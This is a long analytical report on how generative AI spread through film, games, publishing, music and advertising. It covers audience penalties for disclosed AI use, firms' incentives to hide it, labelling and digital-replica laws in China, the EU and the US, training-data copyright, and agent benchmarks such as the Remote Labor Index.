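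In March 2026 Hachette dropped the horror novel *Shy Girl* after readers and journalists suspected that AI had written parts of it. The author denied using AI and blamed an acquaintance who had edited an earlier, self-published edition. Whoever was responsible, the author lost the American release. Few savings from drafting with AI could justify that risk to a novelist with a contract. The risk could also deter honest authors from hiring editors they don't know well.

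The best-known case in games is *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33*, by the French studio Sandfall Interactive. In December 2025 the Indie Game Awards named it game of the year and withdrew the prize two days later. Sandfall had stated at entry that it had used no generative AI, but later confirmed that it had. The game had shipped with a few AI-generated placeholder textures, which the studio soon replaced. The much larger Game Awards, which had given it nine prizes a week earlier, including game of the year, did not withdraw them.

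The Indie Game Awards judged how the studio made the game, while the Game Awards judged the finished product. The Indie Game Awards' strict rule cost Sandfall little, because the game had already sold more than five million copies. A small studio that needed the prize to attract a publisher would have lost far more, so strict award rules probably deter newcomers more than successful firms.

The Authors Guild, the American writers' organisation, labels human work instead. Since January 2025, authors have been able to put its "Human Authored" mark on books they wrote themselves, and minor uses of AI such as spell-checking are allowed. The scheme relies on the author's word, but the mark is a trademark, so the Guild can take legal action against misuse. As AI use spreads, a mark like this becomes more informative than a label on AI work, because a missing AI label may only mean that the author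 didn't disclose using AI.

### Do people dislike the work or the label?

People are poor at recognising AI work without a label. In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, Porter and Machery (2024) showed 1,634 people poems by famous poets and by ChatGPT. Participants identified the source correctly 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. In a second experiment with 696 people, those told a poem was AI-generated rated it lower than those told a person wrote it, regardless of who had written it.

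*Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025) reports a similar result for music. Listeners who were given no labels compared a human piece with an AI piece, once for calm music and once for upbeat music. 13.7% identified the calm pieces correctly, and 56.9% the upbeat ones. Among those who got the calm pieces wrong, 79.1% preferred the AI piece, against 14.3% of those who got them right.

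According to one study, listeners preferred whatever they believed a person had composed. The evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest. They are consistent with a sample of 51 listeners, which would mean that only seven identified the calm pieces correctly and that the 14.3% figure represents one of those seven. The preference could also have shaped the belief, since people who dislike AI may assume that a person composed the piece they enjoyed.

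Experiments that assign labels at random avoid this problem. Raj, Berg and Seamans ran 16 of them between March 2023 and June 2024, with 27,491 participants, and reported the results in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*. People rated creative writing about 6.2% lower on average when told that AI had produced it. The penalty persisted across different kinds of writing and despite several attempts to reduce it. It did not fade during the 15 months of the research, although that is a short time to get used to a technology.

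Human involvement doesn't remove the penalty either. In six experiments reported in *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*, Horton, White and Iyengar (2023) found that people valued pictures less when told that AI had made them, even if they believed a person had collaborated. Participants also thought more highly of human pictures when they compared them with AI ones. A large increase in AI work could therefore raise the value of some human work.

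Believing that a work is by AI affects people's spending less than their ratings. In an experiment published in 2025, the economist Martin Abel and his colleague Reed Johnson gave about 650 people the first part of a short story written by AI. They told half that AI had written it and half that a human had. Participants could then give up some of their pay, or do a tedious transcription task, to read the ending. Those who believed AI had written the story rated it lower, but gave up as much money and time as the others. Nearly 40% of participants later said they would have paid less for an AI story.

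This test may understate the penalty in a bookshop. A reader halfway through a story wants to know how it ends, but a shopper choosing among thousands of novels can easily skip one with an AI label. Even a mild dislike of AI could therefore lose a book many sales.

Sales show that disclosed AI use doesn't prevent a hit. *ARC Raiders*, a multiplayer shooter released in October 2025, sold about 12 million copies within three months, even though its developers disclosed on Steam that they might use AI tools to help create content and its synthetic voices drew some hostile coverage. Nobody knows how many copies it would have sold with recorded voices, but the loss can't have been ruinous. Voices are a minor part of a shooter for players, whereas the writing is most of what a reader pays for in a novel.

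Amazon's book sales can't show how an AI label affects buyers, because buyers there don't see one. Any penalty from a label would add to the ratings gap that Reimers and Waldfogel found.

### When hiding pays

A studio that expects a penalty for AI use can avoid the tool, use it openly or use it secretly. Let *s* be the saving, *L* the income lost if people know from the start, *D* the extra loss if they discover that the studio hid it, and *q* the chance of discovery. Using the tool openly is worth *s* − *L*, and hiding it is worth *s* − *q*(*L* + *D*). A studio therefore does better by hiding its use than by avoiding the tool when *s* is greater than *q*(*L* + *D*).

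The figures below are illustrative, in thousands of dollars.

| Use of AI | Saving | Penalty if open | Extra penalty if hidden, then found | Chance of exposure | Gain if open | Gain if hidden | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early sketches | 50 | 20 | 200 | 10% | 30 | 28 | Use openly |
| Background art | 100 | 300 | 200 | 10% | −200 | 50 | Hide |
| Main character | 200 | 1,000 | 500 | 50% | −800 | −550 | Don't use |

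A stronger stigma does not necessarily reduce AI use. If the penalty for openly using AI for early sketches rose from 20 to 100, the studio would still use it, but secretly, because secret use would be worth 20 while open use would lose money. Stigma prevents AI use only when exposure is likely or very costly. It should therefore deter the use of AI for faces, voices and prose, which outsiders can examine, more than for brainstorming, which leaves no trace in the finished work.

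People in these industries worry about exposure. *The Limits of Disruption*, a study of visual effects workers, notes that in earlier interviews they named reputational risk among their main concerns about generative AI. Sandfall's case also shows that a small leftover can be enough to expose a studio. Every artist who knows about the tool and every file left in a finished game raises the chance of discovery.

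Concealment can distort trends in adoption figures as well as their level. Suppose 40% of game developers use generative AI in two successive years, but the share of users who admit it falls from 90% to 72.5%. Reported use would fall from 36% to 29% although actual use stayed the same. The survey by the Game Developer Collective and Omdia recorded exactly this fall. Anonymous surveys are less prone to this problem than public disclosures, and text detectors avoid it because they don't rely on self-reporting.

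Hidden use also affects comparisons of labelled and unlabelled works. If 20 of every 100 games disclose AI use and another 20 hide it, a quarter of the 80 unlabelled games used AI. Studios with the most to lose are the most likely to hide it, so the labelled group will contain a larger share of cheap games by unknown developers. Poor sales of labelled games could then reflect who made them more than what players think of AI.

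### The Kennedy group's framework

If audiences punished only the uses they object to most, studios would have less reason to hide the others. In August 2026, a group led by the producer Kathleen Kennedy, who ran Lucasfilm until January 2026, and Susan Ruskin of the American Film Institute proposed vocabulary for distinguishing these uses. According to Rushfield (2026), in *First Look*, the group of filmmakers, actors, studio executives and technologists had been meeting privately since November 2023 and issued the document after an event with 120 participants.

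The blog Magpie reports that the document sorts AI use into three classes. Utility techniques are features already built into editing software, such as removing noise or enlarging an image. In "human generative workflows", artists closely control a generative model, train it on their own material and revise the results in detail. Machine-generative work comes from prompts alone and replaces human voices, performances or stories. The group regards work in the first two classes as copyrightable and machine-generative work as probably not.

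The group's example of human control is *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*, an animated short by Connie He that premiered at the Sundance festival in January 2026. The makers trained Google DeepMind's image model on their own art and revised the results repeatedly. Mira Lane, a Google vice-president, also joined the talks at Ruskin's invitation. Studios and technology companies would benefit if audiences came to see such work as respectable, but this doesn't make the distinction wrong.

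The group's copyright claim is too broad under the Copyright Office's current rules. An image may not qualify if the artist merely chose it after fifty revisions, however carefully they supervised it.

The classes would also be hard to police, because nobody can tell from a finished frame how closely an artist controlled it. *Gods Don't Give Gifts* had a human writer, director and voice cast, and it isn't obvious which class its images belong to. An awards jury would need working files, model settings and earlier versions to decide. The Academy may be moving that way. In October its president, Lynette Howell Taylor, told *Variety* that "human-driven" workflows must be at the core of a film and that the Academy has to deal with transparency and disclosure, according to IT之家's Chinese-language report *奥斯卡定调* (2026).

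### A lasting demand or a passing stigma?

NPR reports that the Academy compares AI with sound, colour and computer-generated imagery, all of which it came to accept. There are signs that the stigma against AI will fade too. HKU Common Core's *A review of Generative AI in Creative Industries and Cultural Professions* summarises 57 studies, in which younger professionals tended to regard AI as another digital tool while senior ones feared for their expertise. As younger workers become jurors and editors, some penalties should weaken. Abel's readers also paid as much for a story they believed a machine had written, which suggests that some of the dislike does not affect how people behave.

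But the same review found that fields such as literary fiction and classical music, which value pure creativity and physical skill, resisted AI more than commercial fields. Some listeners also object for reasons unrelated to quality. *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025) analysed 178 written answers and found that many people rejected AI music on principle, while others judged it by ethical criteria or valued an artist's personality and history. Better models won't satisfy listeners who want a song to come from someone's lived experience.

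Chess programs have been stronger than any human player for about two decades, yet sponsors and audiences still pay for tournaments between people because they care who is playing. Audiences also care a good deal about who is acting, singing or writing literary fiction. But few viewers care who removed the wires from a stunt scene, and a prize for doing it by hand would attract little interest.

Prestige will therefore probably protect some human work permanently, while the stigma on other uses of AI fades. The line between them is likely to run roughly where the Academy has drawn it for acting and writing. That line is much less secure in animation, where audiences know the characters better than the people who draw them. If viewers embrace generated cartoons while juries exclude them, the animation rule will look like the profession protecting itself. If viewers stay away even when they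 can't see a difference, there is real demand for human animators, and studios will have a reason to prove that they employ them.

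## What have governments required?

A union or a prize jury can make rules only for people who want to deal with it. An advertiser who has signed no union contract can ignore SAG-AFTRA, and an anonymous song uploader can ignore the Grammys. Governments can bind both, and several now regulate how companies label AI-made media, copy people's faces and voices, and train models on copyrighted work. Outside China, most of these laws came after private rules on the same subject and are less strict.

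### Labels

China has the strictest labelling rules. Its Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025 and require two marks, one that people can see or hear and one hidden in the file's metadata. Companies that run AI generators must add both. People who post AI content must declare it, and platforms must check uploads for the hidden mark and label anything they suspect is AI-generated. A text label on a video must stay up for at least two seconds and be at least 5% as tall as the picture's shorter side, which is 54 pixels on a standard vertical phone video.

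The Chinese rules contain no exemption for art. An AI company may supply a file without the visible label if the user asks for one and accepts responsibility for labelling it, and the company must then keep a record for at least six months. A film studio can therefore edit footage that has no visible label, but it must label what it posts.

The European Union divides disclosure duties between the company that supplies an AI tool and the company that uses it. Under Article 50 of the AI Act, the supplier must mark generated sound, images, video and text so that software can detect them. The user must disclose deepfakes, which the Act defines as AI-made or altered images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. If the deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work, the user can disclose it in a way that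 doesn't spoil the work. For a film, a line in the credits might be enough.

For text, the duty to label covers only writing that informs the public on matters of public interest, and it does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Politico's unedited summaries would have needed a label, but most of the machine-written newspaper articles that Russell and colleagues detected would not have, provided an editor had read them.

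These duties began on 2 August 2026, as planned. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that an amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 but left the transparency rules almost unchanged. The one concession gave suppliers of generators already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable mark, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

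New York's law is much narrower and covers only advertisements. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) requires a business that produces an advert for its goods or services to conspicuously disclose a synthetic performer if it knows that one appears. The definition includes performers made with any "software algorithm", so it also covers computer graphics made without generative AI. The law exempts audio adverts, AI translation of a human performer, and the newspapers and broadcasters that carry the advert. It also exempts adverts for films, games and other expressive works if the synthetic performer is used consistently with the work itself.

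New York's law took effect on 9 June 2026, when no other state had such a rule and a similar bill was pending in California, according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI Actors, Real Penalties*. Hilfer's (2026) *New York Regulates AI-Generated and Posthumous Images* notes that the law's future is slightly uncertain, because a presidential executive order has left it unclear whether federal law will override such state rules.

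### Faces and voices

Since 1 January 2025, California and New York have limited contracts in which performers grant rights to their digital replicas. A replica clause is unenforceable only if the replica replaces work the performer would otherwise have done in person, the contract lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, and the performer had neither a lawyer negotiating the replica terms nor a union contract covering them.

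The third condition means that these laws mainly help people outside the unions, and even they get little protection. A young actor with no lawyer can still sign away a replica if the contract describes the uses clearly. If the clause is vague, the producer doesn't pay a fine, and the actor can only refuse the replica, probably after an expensive argument. Both states also require the heirs' consent for certain replicas of dead performers, though California exempts uses such as parody, news and documentary.

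The federal NO FAKES Act would give every American a right over digital replicas of their voice and likeness, whether or not they had signed anything. It would make companies liable for distributing unauthorised replicas, and platforms liable for hosting them if they know the person did not consent, with exceptions for speech that the First Amendment protects. S&P Global (2026) reports that Hollywood, the record industry and major technology firms all support it. According to Piracy Monitor, the bill would also pre-empt future state laws on replicas. This may partly explain the technology firms' support, since one national rule is easier to follow than separate state laws.

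The Senate Judiciary Committee voted unanimously to advance the bill on 18 June 2026. On 30 September, its Republican sponsor, Marsha Blackburn, tried to pass it on the Senate floor, but Ted Cruz, also a Republican, blocked it alone, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Congress had not enacted it by early December. An earlier version dates from 2024. If the current one doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

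Denmark's proposal has been delayed almost as often. A first draft held by the Danish Parliament would have taken effect on 31 March 2026. By January the expected date was July, according to the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026). B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) reports that the government introduced the bill in October and that the culture minister, Zenia Stampe, hopes it will take effect at the New Year.

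Denmark's bill would amend copyright law to ban people from sharing realistic AI imitations of others without consent. It would allow satire, parody and political or social criticism unless they amount to misinformation that seriously endangers others, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). EPRS explains that under EU rules, someone who reports a post to a platform must show why it is illegal, and the Danish law would supply that reason. The law would therefore work mostly by getting material taken down after publication, and would affect a producer planning a film less than a singer whose cloned voice is already circulating.

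### Training data

The European Union set its basic rule on AI training in 2019, before most people had heard of generative AI. Anyone may copy works they can lawfully access to analyse them by computer, unless the owner has expressly reserved that right, which for online material means using a machine-readable signal. Research organisations may copy works even if the owner has opted out. Since August 2025, the AI Act has also required developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for finding and respecting these opt-outs.

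An opt-out requires copyright owners to act, and they may not control every copy of their work. A novelist can put an opt-out signal on a personal website but not on a stranger's blog that quotes three chapters, and a signal added today can't remove the book from a model trained last year. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI because its models had memorised song lyrics, and held that the exception for text and data mining didn't cover keeping the lyrics in the model.

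Japan gives copyright owners no opt-out. Since 2019 its Copyright Act has allowed anyone, including companies, to use works for purposes other than enjoying what they express, such as data analysis. The main limit is that the use must not unreasonably harm the owner's interests. Official guidance from 2024 suggests that the exception does not cover training a model to reproduce particular works' creative expression, or copying a database that its owner sells for analysis.

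Britain permits this kind of copying only for non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government proposed a European-style exception with an opt-out, and musicians and authors objected loudly. In its report of 18 March 2026 it dropped that preference without choosing another, so the existing law remains in force. According to Davies, the government instead promised a consultation on digital replicas, a taskforce on labels, a review of how creators can control their work online, and a working group on licensing for small organisations.

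British copyright law is strict as written, but it does little to restrain British users of AI. Getty Images, the picture agency, dropped its claim that Stability AI had broken British law by training an image generator, because it could not show that the training took place in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court decided that the finished model was not an infringing copy, a ruling Getty has challenged. If the ruling stands, developers can train a model in a country with looser laws and sell it in Britain.

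### Paying for adoption

Governments also encourage the use of generative AI, sometimes while still arguing about the rules. Davies's adoption plan of June 2026 recommends grants for small creative firms, vouchers for legal and technical advice, shared places to test software, and a single toolkit of guidance and template policies. It argues that existing funds favour inventing technology over paying for its adoption, including staff training and redesigned work. But the plan is an independent report with no budget, and its firmest commitments are Davies's own roundtables, roadshows and short films.

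Film subsidies have much more money behind them, and many discourage AI use even though their rules don't cover it. A typical tax credit refunds a share of what a producer spends locally, largely on wages. Suppose an effects team costs $100,000 and the credit is 35%, the base rate California adopted in 2025. After the credit, the team costs the producer $65,000. If a $40,000 AI service bought from abroad earns no credit, switching to it saves $25,000, compared with $60,000 if there were no credit for the team. With a credit rate *r* and wages *W*, software that earns no credit saves money only if it costs less than (1 − *r*)*W*.

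Some schemes also reward human authorship directly. One way for a film to qualify as British for tax relief is to earn 18 of 35 points on a cultural test. One point depends on the composer's nationality or residence, so a film with AI-generated music would presumably lose it, though this would make little difference to most films. Canada's broadcasting regulator decided in November 2025 that people must hold the key creative positions for a programme to count as Canadian, a status that affects funding and broadcasters' obligations. By contrast, South Korea's content agency, KOCCA, runs grants specifically for works made with AI.

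### One advertisement in three cities

Suppose an American shoe company uses a commercial AI tool to generate a 20-second video in which a woman who resembles no real person jogs down a street and praises the shoes. The company shows the video online in New York, Paris and Shanghai.

In New York, the company must disclose the synthetic performer conspicuously, but the statute, which Cooley's *New York Enacts ‘Synthetic Performer’ Disclosure Law for Advertisements* (2026) and several other legal guides cover, never defines "conspicuously". The law applies to any advert that reaches consumers in the state, wherever the company has its headquarters, according to Crowell & Moring's *Synthetic Performers, Real Consequences* (2026). A first violation costs $1,000 and each later one $5,000. If the company made ten unlabelled versions and each counted separately, it would owe $46,000, but the statute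 doesn't specify how to count violations. The website that ran the advert would owe nothing.

In Paris, the toolmaker is responsible for the hidden mark. It is less clear whether the shoe company must add a visible notice. The woman isn't an existing person, so the video isn't a deepfake under a narrow reading of the definition. But the definition also covers places and objects, and a viewer might mistake the generated Rue de Rivoli for the real one. If the video is a deepfake but counts as evidently creative, the company would still need to include a discreet notice. A cautious lawyer would advise the company to label the advert.

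In Shanghai, the company clearly must declare that the video is AI-generated when it uploads it, and viewers must see a label whether or not the woman resembles a real person. If the American tool's hidden mark doesn't follow the Chinese format, the platform may still detect the video and label it as suspected AI. These rules govern online services, so they might not cover a poster in a metro station.

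A two-second opening caption reading "AI-generated person", in the local language and large enough for the Chinese standard, would probably satisfy the labelling laws in all three cities. Adding it costs almost nothing, but it could reduce sales if viewers think less of the shoes, and the company would have to weigh that against the fee for an actor. The labelling laws don't require the company to pay anyone or ask anyone's permission for inventing the woman.

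### Slower than contracts, and usually weaker

| Subject | Private rule | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Replicas of living performers | SAG-AFTRA's film contract, November 2023: consent and pay | California and New York, January 2025: some vague clauses unenforceable |
| Synthetic performers in adverts | Commercials Contracts, 2025: a fee if they appear beside human principals | New York, June 2026: a label |
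| Telling the public about AI | Steam's disclosure form, January 2024 | EU, August 2026 |

The delay ranges from about a year to two and a half years, and in each of the first two rows the law requires less than the union terms. New York's definition of a synthetic performer closely resembles the union's, and its replica law does not apply where a union contract already covers the performer. These statutes look like an attempt to extend a milder version of the union terms to everyone else.

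China was an exception in regulating early. Its rules on "deep synthesis" took effect in January 2023, ten months before the Hollywood actors' contract, and required some labels as well as consent from people whose faces or voices a tool edited. China also has the clearest record of enforcement. In February 2026, its internet regulator announced that it had acted against more than 13,000 accounts in a campaign over unlabelled AI content, although some of those accounts were posting deceptive content that would have been illegal anyway.

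Elsewhere there has been little time for enforcement. By early December 2026, New York's advertising law had been in force for six months and the European duties for four. According to McDermott's *New York’s synthetic performer disclosure law*, the New York law gives private individuals no express right to sue, so enforcement probably falls to the state's attorney general. That office has larger cases to pursue than violations with a $1,000 penalty. Netflix, by contrast, can enforce its rules by refusing a programme.

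Uncertain law could still slow firms down even if nobody is enforcing it, but the British evidence suggests that this effect is small. Davies cites an official survey in which creative businesses most often named a lack of trust in AI products' safety or transparency as a barrier, at 10.1%. Uncertainty about regulation ranked lower. Firms that worry about the law may describe their worry as a lack of trust, but even the combined figure would be well short of a majority.

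Japan's permissive copyright law hasn't produced an obvious lead in adoption either. In a 2025 survey by CESA, the country's games industry association, 51% of companies used generative AI. In GDC's survey, 52% of respondents, who were mostly Western, reported use at their company or department. CESA surveyed only about 54 companies and the questions differed, so Japan could still have a modest lead, but probably not a large one.

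## Were institutions the brake, or was the technology not ready?

Laws seem to have slowed few media companies directly, which leaves private rules and contracts, weak tools and reluctant audiences as the main explanations for slow uptake. Few rules applied to the kinds of media work where generative AI spread quickly, so that work helps to distinguish between these explanations. If rules were the main obstacle, uptake there should have been fast from 2022, rather than only after the tools improved.

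### Where generative AI spread quickly

American political campaigns went from almost no AI adverts to a great many within one election cycle. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) cites a count by Poynter, a journalism institute, that is more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, which implies spending of at most about $60,000 in 2024. The $187 million covers showing the adverts, not making them, and is under 2% of the roughly $10.8 billion that the tracking firm AdImpact expected political advertisers to spend over the whole cycle.

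University researchers find political adverts that use AI by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and looking for generated images in the adverts they already track, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026). They had found 33 adverts costing about $20 million by late May, and 164 costing just under $80 million by early September. The total reached $137 million in mid-October, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026). Part of this rise is the usual increase in campaign spending as voting approaches.

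Few of the usual frictions apply to a political advert. A candidate is both client and producer, and broadcasters may not censor candidates' adverts. The advert has no use after the election, so ownership hardly matters. No federal rule requires an AI disclaimer, and Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, attribute the many adverts without one to patchy state laws. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, puts the share of videos without a disclaimer above 70%. The true share is probably higher, because a disclaimer makes an advert easier for researchers to find.

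Candidates had nearly all of these freedoms in 2024 too, but hardly used AI. The tools improved between the two election cycles. OpenAI showed its video generator Sora in early 2024 but didn't release it until that December, and Google's Veo 3, which generates speech along with the picture, followed in May 2025. This timing is some of the best evidence that weak tools held back uptake. It isn't conclusive, since consultants may have needed a cycle to learn the tools, and researchers probably searched harder for AI use in 2026.

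Republican candidates and groups accounted for 83% of the spending on AI adverts that Wesleyan had found by September, and Democratic ones for 14%, although both could buy the same software under the same laws. Money doesn't explain this sixfold gap, because Democrats had caught up in the number of Senate adverts on broadcast television by October. Democratic campaigns rely more on union support and probably feared a backlash, so concern for their reputation may have held them back even though the tools were ready. A few large Republican spenders could also account for much of the gap. Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, notes that the adverts' effect on voters is still unknown, so it is unclear whether the Democrats' caution hurt them.

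Small commercial advertisers moved earlier. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said in January 2025 that more than four million advertisers used its generative tools, up from one million six months before. Most of these tools rewrite text or vary an image, and video came later. In June 2025 Kalshi, a company that runs betting markets on real events, aired an AI-generated advert during the NBA basketball finals. Its maker said the advert had cost about $2,000.

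Vertical dramas are serials framed upright for phones, with episodes of a minute or two. In 2024 the Chinese market for them was worth about 50 billion yuan, more than the country's cinemas took. That boom came from dramas with human actors. Generative AI became important in 2025, when Chinese studios began to mass-produce animated serials known as *manju*, so the popularity of vertical drama is a poor measure of AI use.

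In the United States, vertical drama has grown largely outside union contracts. Even a major studio making a vertical drama would use a side agreement with negotiable rates and without all the usual terms, according to the Association of Talent Agents. Non-union producers could have used synthetic performers from the beginning, but they mostly hired actors cheaply and shot whole series in a week or two. Union rules can't explain that choice, so either synthetic actors weren't good enough or human ones were cheap enough.

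Machine translation was in wide commercial use before ChatGPT, but generative AI made it much more fluent. In an early 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British writers' union, 36% of translators said they had already lost work to generative AI. Dubbing followed about a year later. In December 2024 YouTube extended automatic dubbing to hundreds of thousands of channels, and a year later about six million viewers a day were watching at least ten minutes of dubbed video, a small share of YouTube's total audience. Studios moved more cautiously. Amazon tried AI-aided dubbing on 12 licensed titles in March 2025, and later that year withdrew AI-voiced English versions of several Japanese animations after viewers complained.

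Stock image libraries, which sell ready-made pictures to designers and publishers, changed first. Adobe Stock began accepting generated images in December 2022, and by spring 2025 they made up nearly half of its library, according to a count by the photographer Robert Kneschke. Library size is a poor measure of sales, but buyers had also begun to make their own pictures. The economist Ozge Demirci and colleagues found that advertised jobs for image creation on a large freelance platform fell by 17% after the first popular image generators appeared.

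| Use | Sign of scale | Take-off | Frictions largely absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock images | Nearly half of Adobe Stock's library | 2023 | Performers' consent, a buyer's approval before production |
| Small online adverts | Over four million advertisers using Meta's tools | Late 2024 | Outside clients, union terms, need for lasting ownership |
| Automatic dubbing on YouTube | Six million viewers a day | 2025 | Separate contracts with actors and distributors |
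| AI-animated short serials, China | No reliable count | 2025 | Union bargaining, scattered rights |
| Political adverts, US | $187 million of promotion | 2026 | Federal disclosure, gatekeepers, need for lasting ownership |

Generated still images and text spread first, then speech and song, then video. This sequence matches the order in which the models improved. The rules don't explain it, since all five uses met fairly little friction throughout. Machine-written books appeared on Amazon in large numbers in 2023, but generated songs did not pass a tenth of Deezer's uploads until 2025.

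These cases are also a weaker test of institutions because audiences who dislike AI have little chance to refuse it. Viewers don't choose adverts, and designers choose stock images on behalf of readers. Fast uptake may therefore reflect audiences' inability to reject AI as much as the absence of unions that could block it. Dubbing is a partial exception, since viewers forced Amazon to back down.

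### When did the tools become good enough?

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps, can complete whole freelance projects. Its 240 finished projects, bought or borrowed from professionals, include animation, music, sound editing, illustration and games. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200, though the mean cost was $633. Each agent received the client's brief and files. Three human judges then decided by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the result as being at least as good as the professional's.

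In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Those six were worth $1,720, so it earned 1.2% of the available money. The few successes across all the agents were mostly creative, such as making sound effects for a retro video game, separating a singer from the accompaniment, and making pictures for adverts. Failures were often basic. Some agents delivered eight-second videos when the client had asked for eight minutes. Eight seconds is about the length of a single clip from the video generator they had.

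*Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) reported that the best score was about 16% by July 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November, and about 21% for both Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score rose about sixteenfold in 13 months.

Some of the rise is due to a better set-up for the agents. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that in the summer tests each agent had up to 24 hours, a computer with more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised drafts until they improved. This makes the results harder to compare with those from 2025, but a studio that buys AI now can use much the same set-up.

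The summer results also show that good-looking output can fall short of professional work. For a brief requesting a bathroom design, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model that should have produced the picture was misshapen and untextured. A film studio needs the 3D model because the camera will move and the director will ask for changes. In another brief, a 60-second animated advert for a tree surgeon, newer AI models produced smoother movement that fitted the voiceover better, but Fable 5's version still wasn't fit to sell.

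A studio might have been right to ignore these agents in 2025. Suppose it lets an agent try a job first and hires a freelancer only if the agent fails. If the freelancer costs *H*, the attempt and the checking cost *g*, and the agent succeeds with probability *p*, the expected cost is *g* + (1 − *p*)*H*. Trying the agent first therefore saves money only when *H* is greater than *g*/*p*.

The figures below assume that a person paid $60 an hour spends 11 minutes checking, about as long as the judges took. The agents' costs are the test's spending limits for summer 2026, $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, even for earlier and later scores.

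| Best agent's score | Cost of an attempt and a check | Freelance price above which trying AI pays |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (October 2025) | $61 | $2,440 |
| 15.8% (summer 2026) | $161 | $1,020 |
| 41.3% (November 2026) | $161 | $390 |

On these assumptions, trying an agent on a project of average price made sense only from some point in the second half of 2026. That date would be earlier if agents spend less than the limit, which they may. The calculation also assumes that agents do equally well on cheap and expensive projects. The Center for AI Safety found that agents were no less successful on projects that took people longer, which supports this assumption, but the six projects on which agents succeeded in 2025 were cheaper than average.

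Professionals rarely hand over a whole project, however. A visual effects artist can generate ten versions of a background in a few minutes, reject nine at a glance and finish the last by hand. Checking takes almost no time, so a tool that usually fails can still be worth using. This explains how Netflix's partners could use generative AI widely by July 2026, when the best agents still failed at five projects in six. Weak tools therefore explain why use is shallow much better than they explain why it is not widespread.

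Technical limits are also a poor explanation for slow uptake in writing. Mazeika and colleagues left content writing out of the index because AI could already do many of the projects. GDPval, a test OpenAI published in September 2025, supports this. It compares models with experienced professionals on tasks from 44 occupations, including editors, journalists, producers and film editors. At launch, expert judges rated the best model's work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of tasks. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. In the first results, models did far better on editors' written tasks than on film and video editors' work. The later scores average all the occupations, so they don't show whether video caught up.

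One model scored 47.6% on GDPval within weeks of another scoring 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index because GDPval sets shorter tasks with a well-defined product, mostly documents, while the Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects that often need several linked files. Even the Remote Labor Index leaves out much of media work, because it excludes projects that require teamwork or conversation with the client, which covers most of what happens between a director and an effects house. Brand and Burnham (2026) conclude in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that progress on such tests should go with real usefulness, but that high scores would not mean AI could do entire jobs.

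A chatbot that passes a writing test may still not be ready to report news, because a publisher has to catch every error it makes. The journalists' union at Politico complained of errors in machine-written reports that no editor had checked. An editor who refused to let a chatbot report in 2025 was responding to a weakness in the tool as well as to professional custom, but had less reason to refuse its help with headlines or translation.

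In film, animation and games, the software couldn't do the work between 2022 and 2025, so the slow replacement of people in those years is very weak evidence about institutions. For prose and still images, the tools were good enough for many uses by 2023 or 2024, and a delay after that needs an explanation other than the technology's limits.

### Comparing like with like

Netflix has used AI less in acting than in post-production. The company, budget and software are the same, but union rules, weak tools and viewers' dislike would each produce this difference. Dubbing is a better test because, from late 2023, the same actors' union contract let studios dub a performance with a digital replica without asking the actor. Few did so on a large scale in the next two years. Foreign voice actors have their own unions and contracts, so the studios weren't wholly free, but American consent rules can't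 have been the main obstacle.

The comparison between union and non-union work is also consistent with a modest union effect on AI uptake in screen acting and almost none in games development. Studios used AI sooner in visual effects, where most artists lack a union contract. But non-union vertical dramas kept hiring actors, and most non-union game developers in the United States didn't use generative AI at work in early 2026. Employers choose where to work partly because of union rules, so union and non-union projects also differ in budget, audience and ambition.

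Text gives the best comparison of open and closed channels, because researchers ran the same detector, Pangram, on several kinds of writing and everyone had access to the same chatbots. In the summer of 2025, AI text appeared in over half of new Kindle books, about a quarter of American press releases and 9% of newspaper articles. Books on Amazon had passed 9% during 2023, so newspapers were about two years behind. Two years is a rough upper limit on how long newsroom rules, editors and reputation delayed AI writing, because some of the gap must reflect the greater need for accuracy in news, and many new Amazon authors would never have written a book without the software.

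Stock libraries are a comparison with fewer such differences. Getty Images banned generated pictures from its contributors in September 2022, three months before Adobe, which sells to similar customers, started accepting them. Adobe's library filled with generated images while Getty's rule kept them out, which shows that a gatekeeper's ban can work on its own platform. Getty's ban did little to reduce the total number of generated images, because contributors could upload them to Adobe instead.

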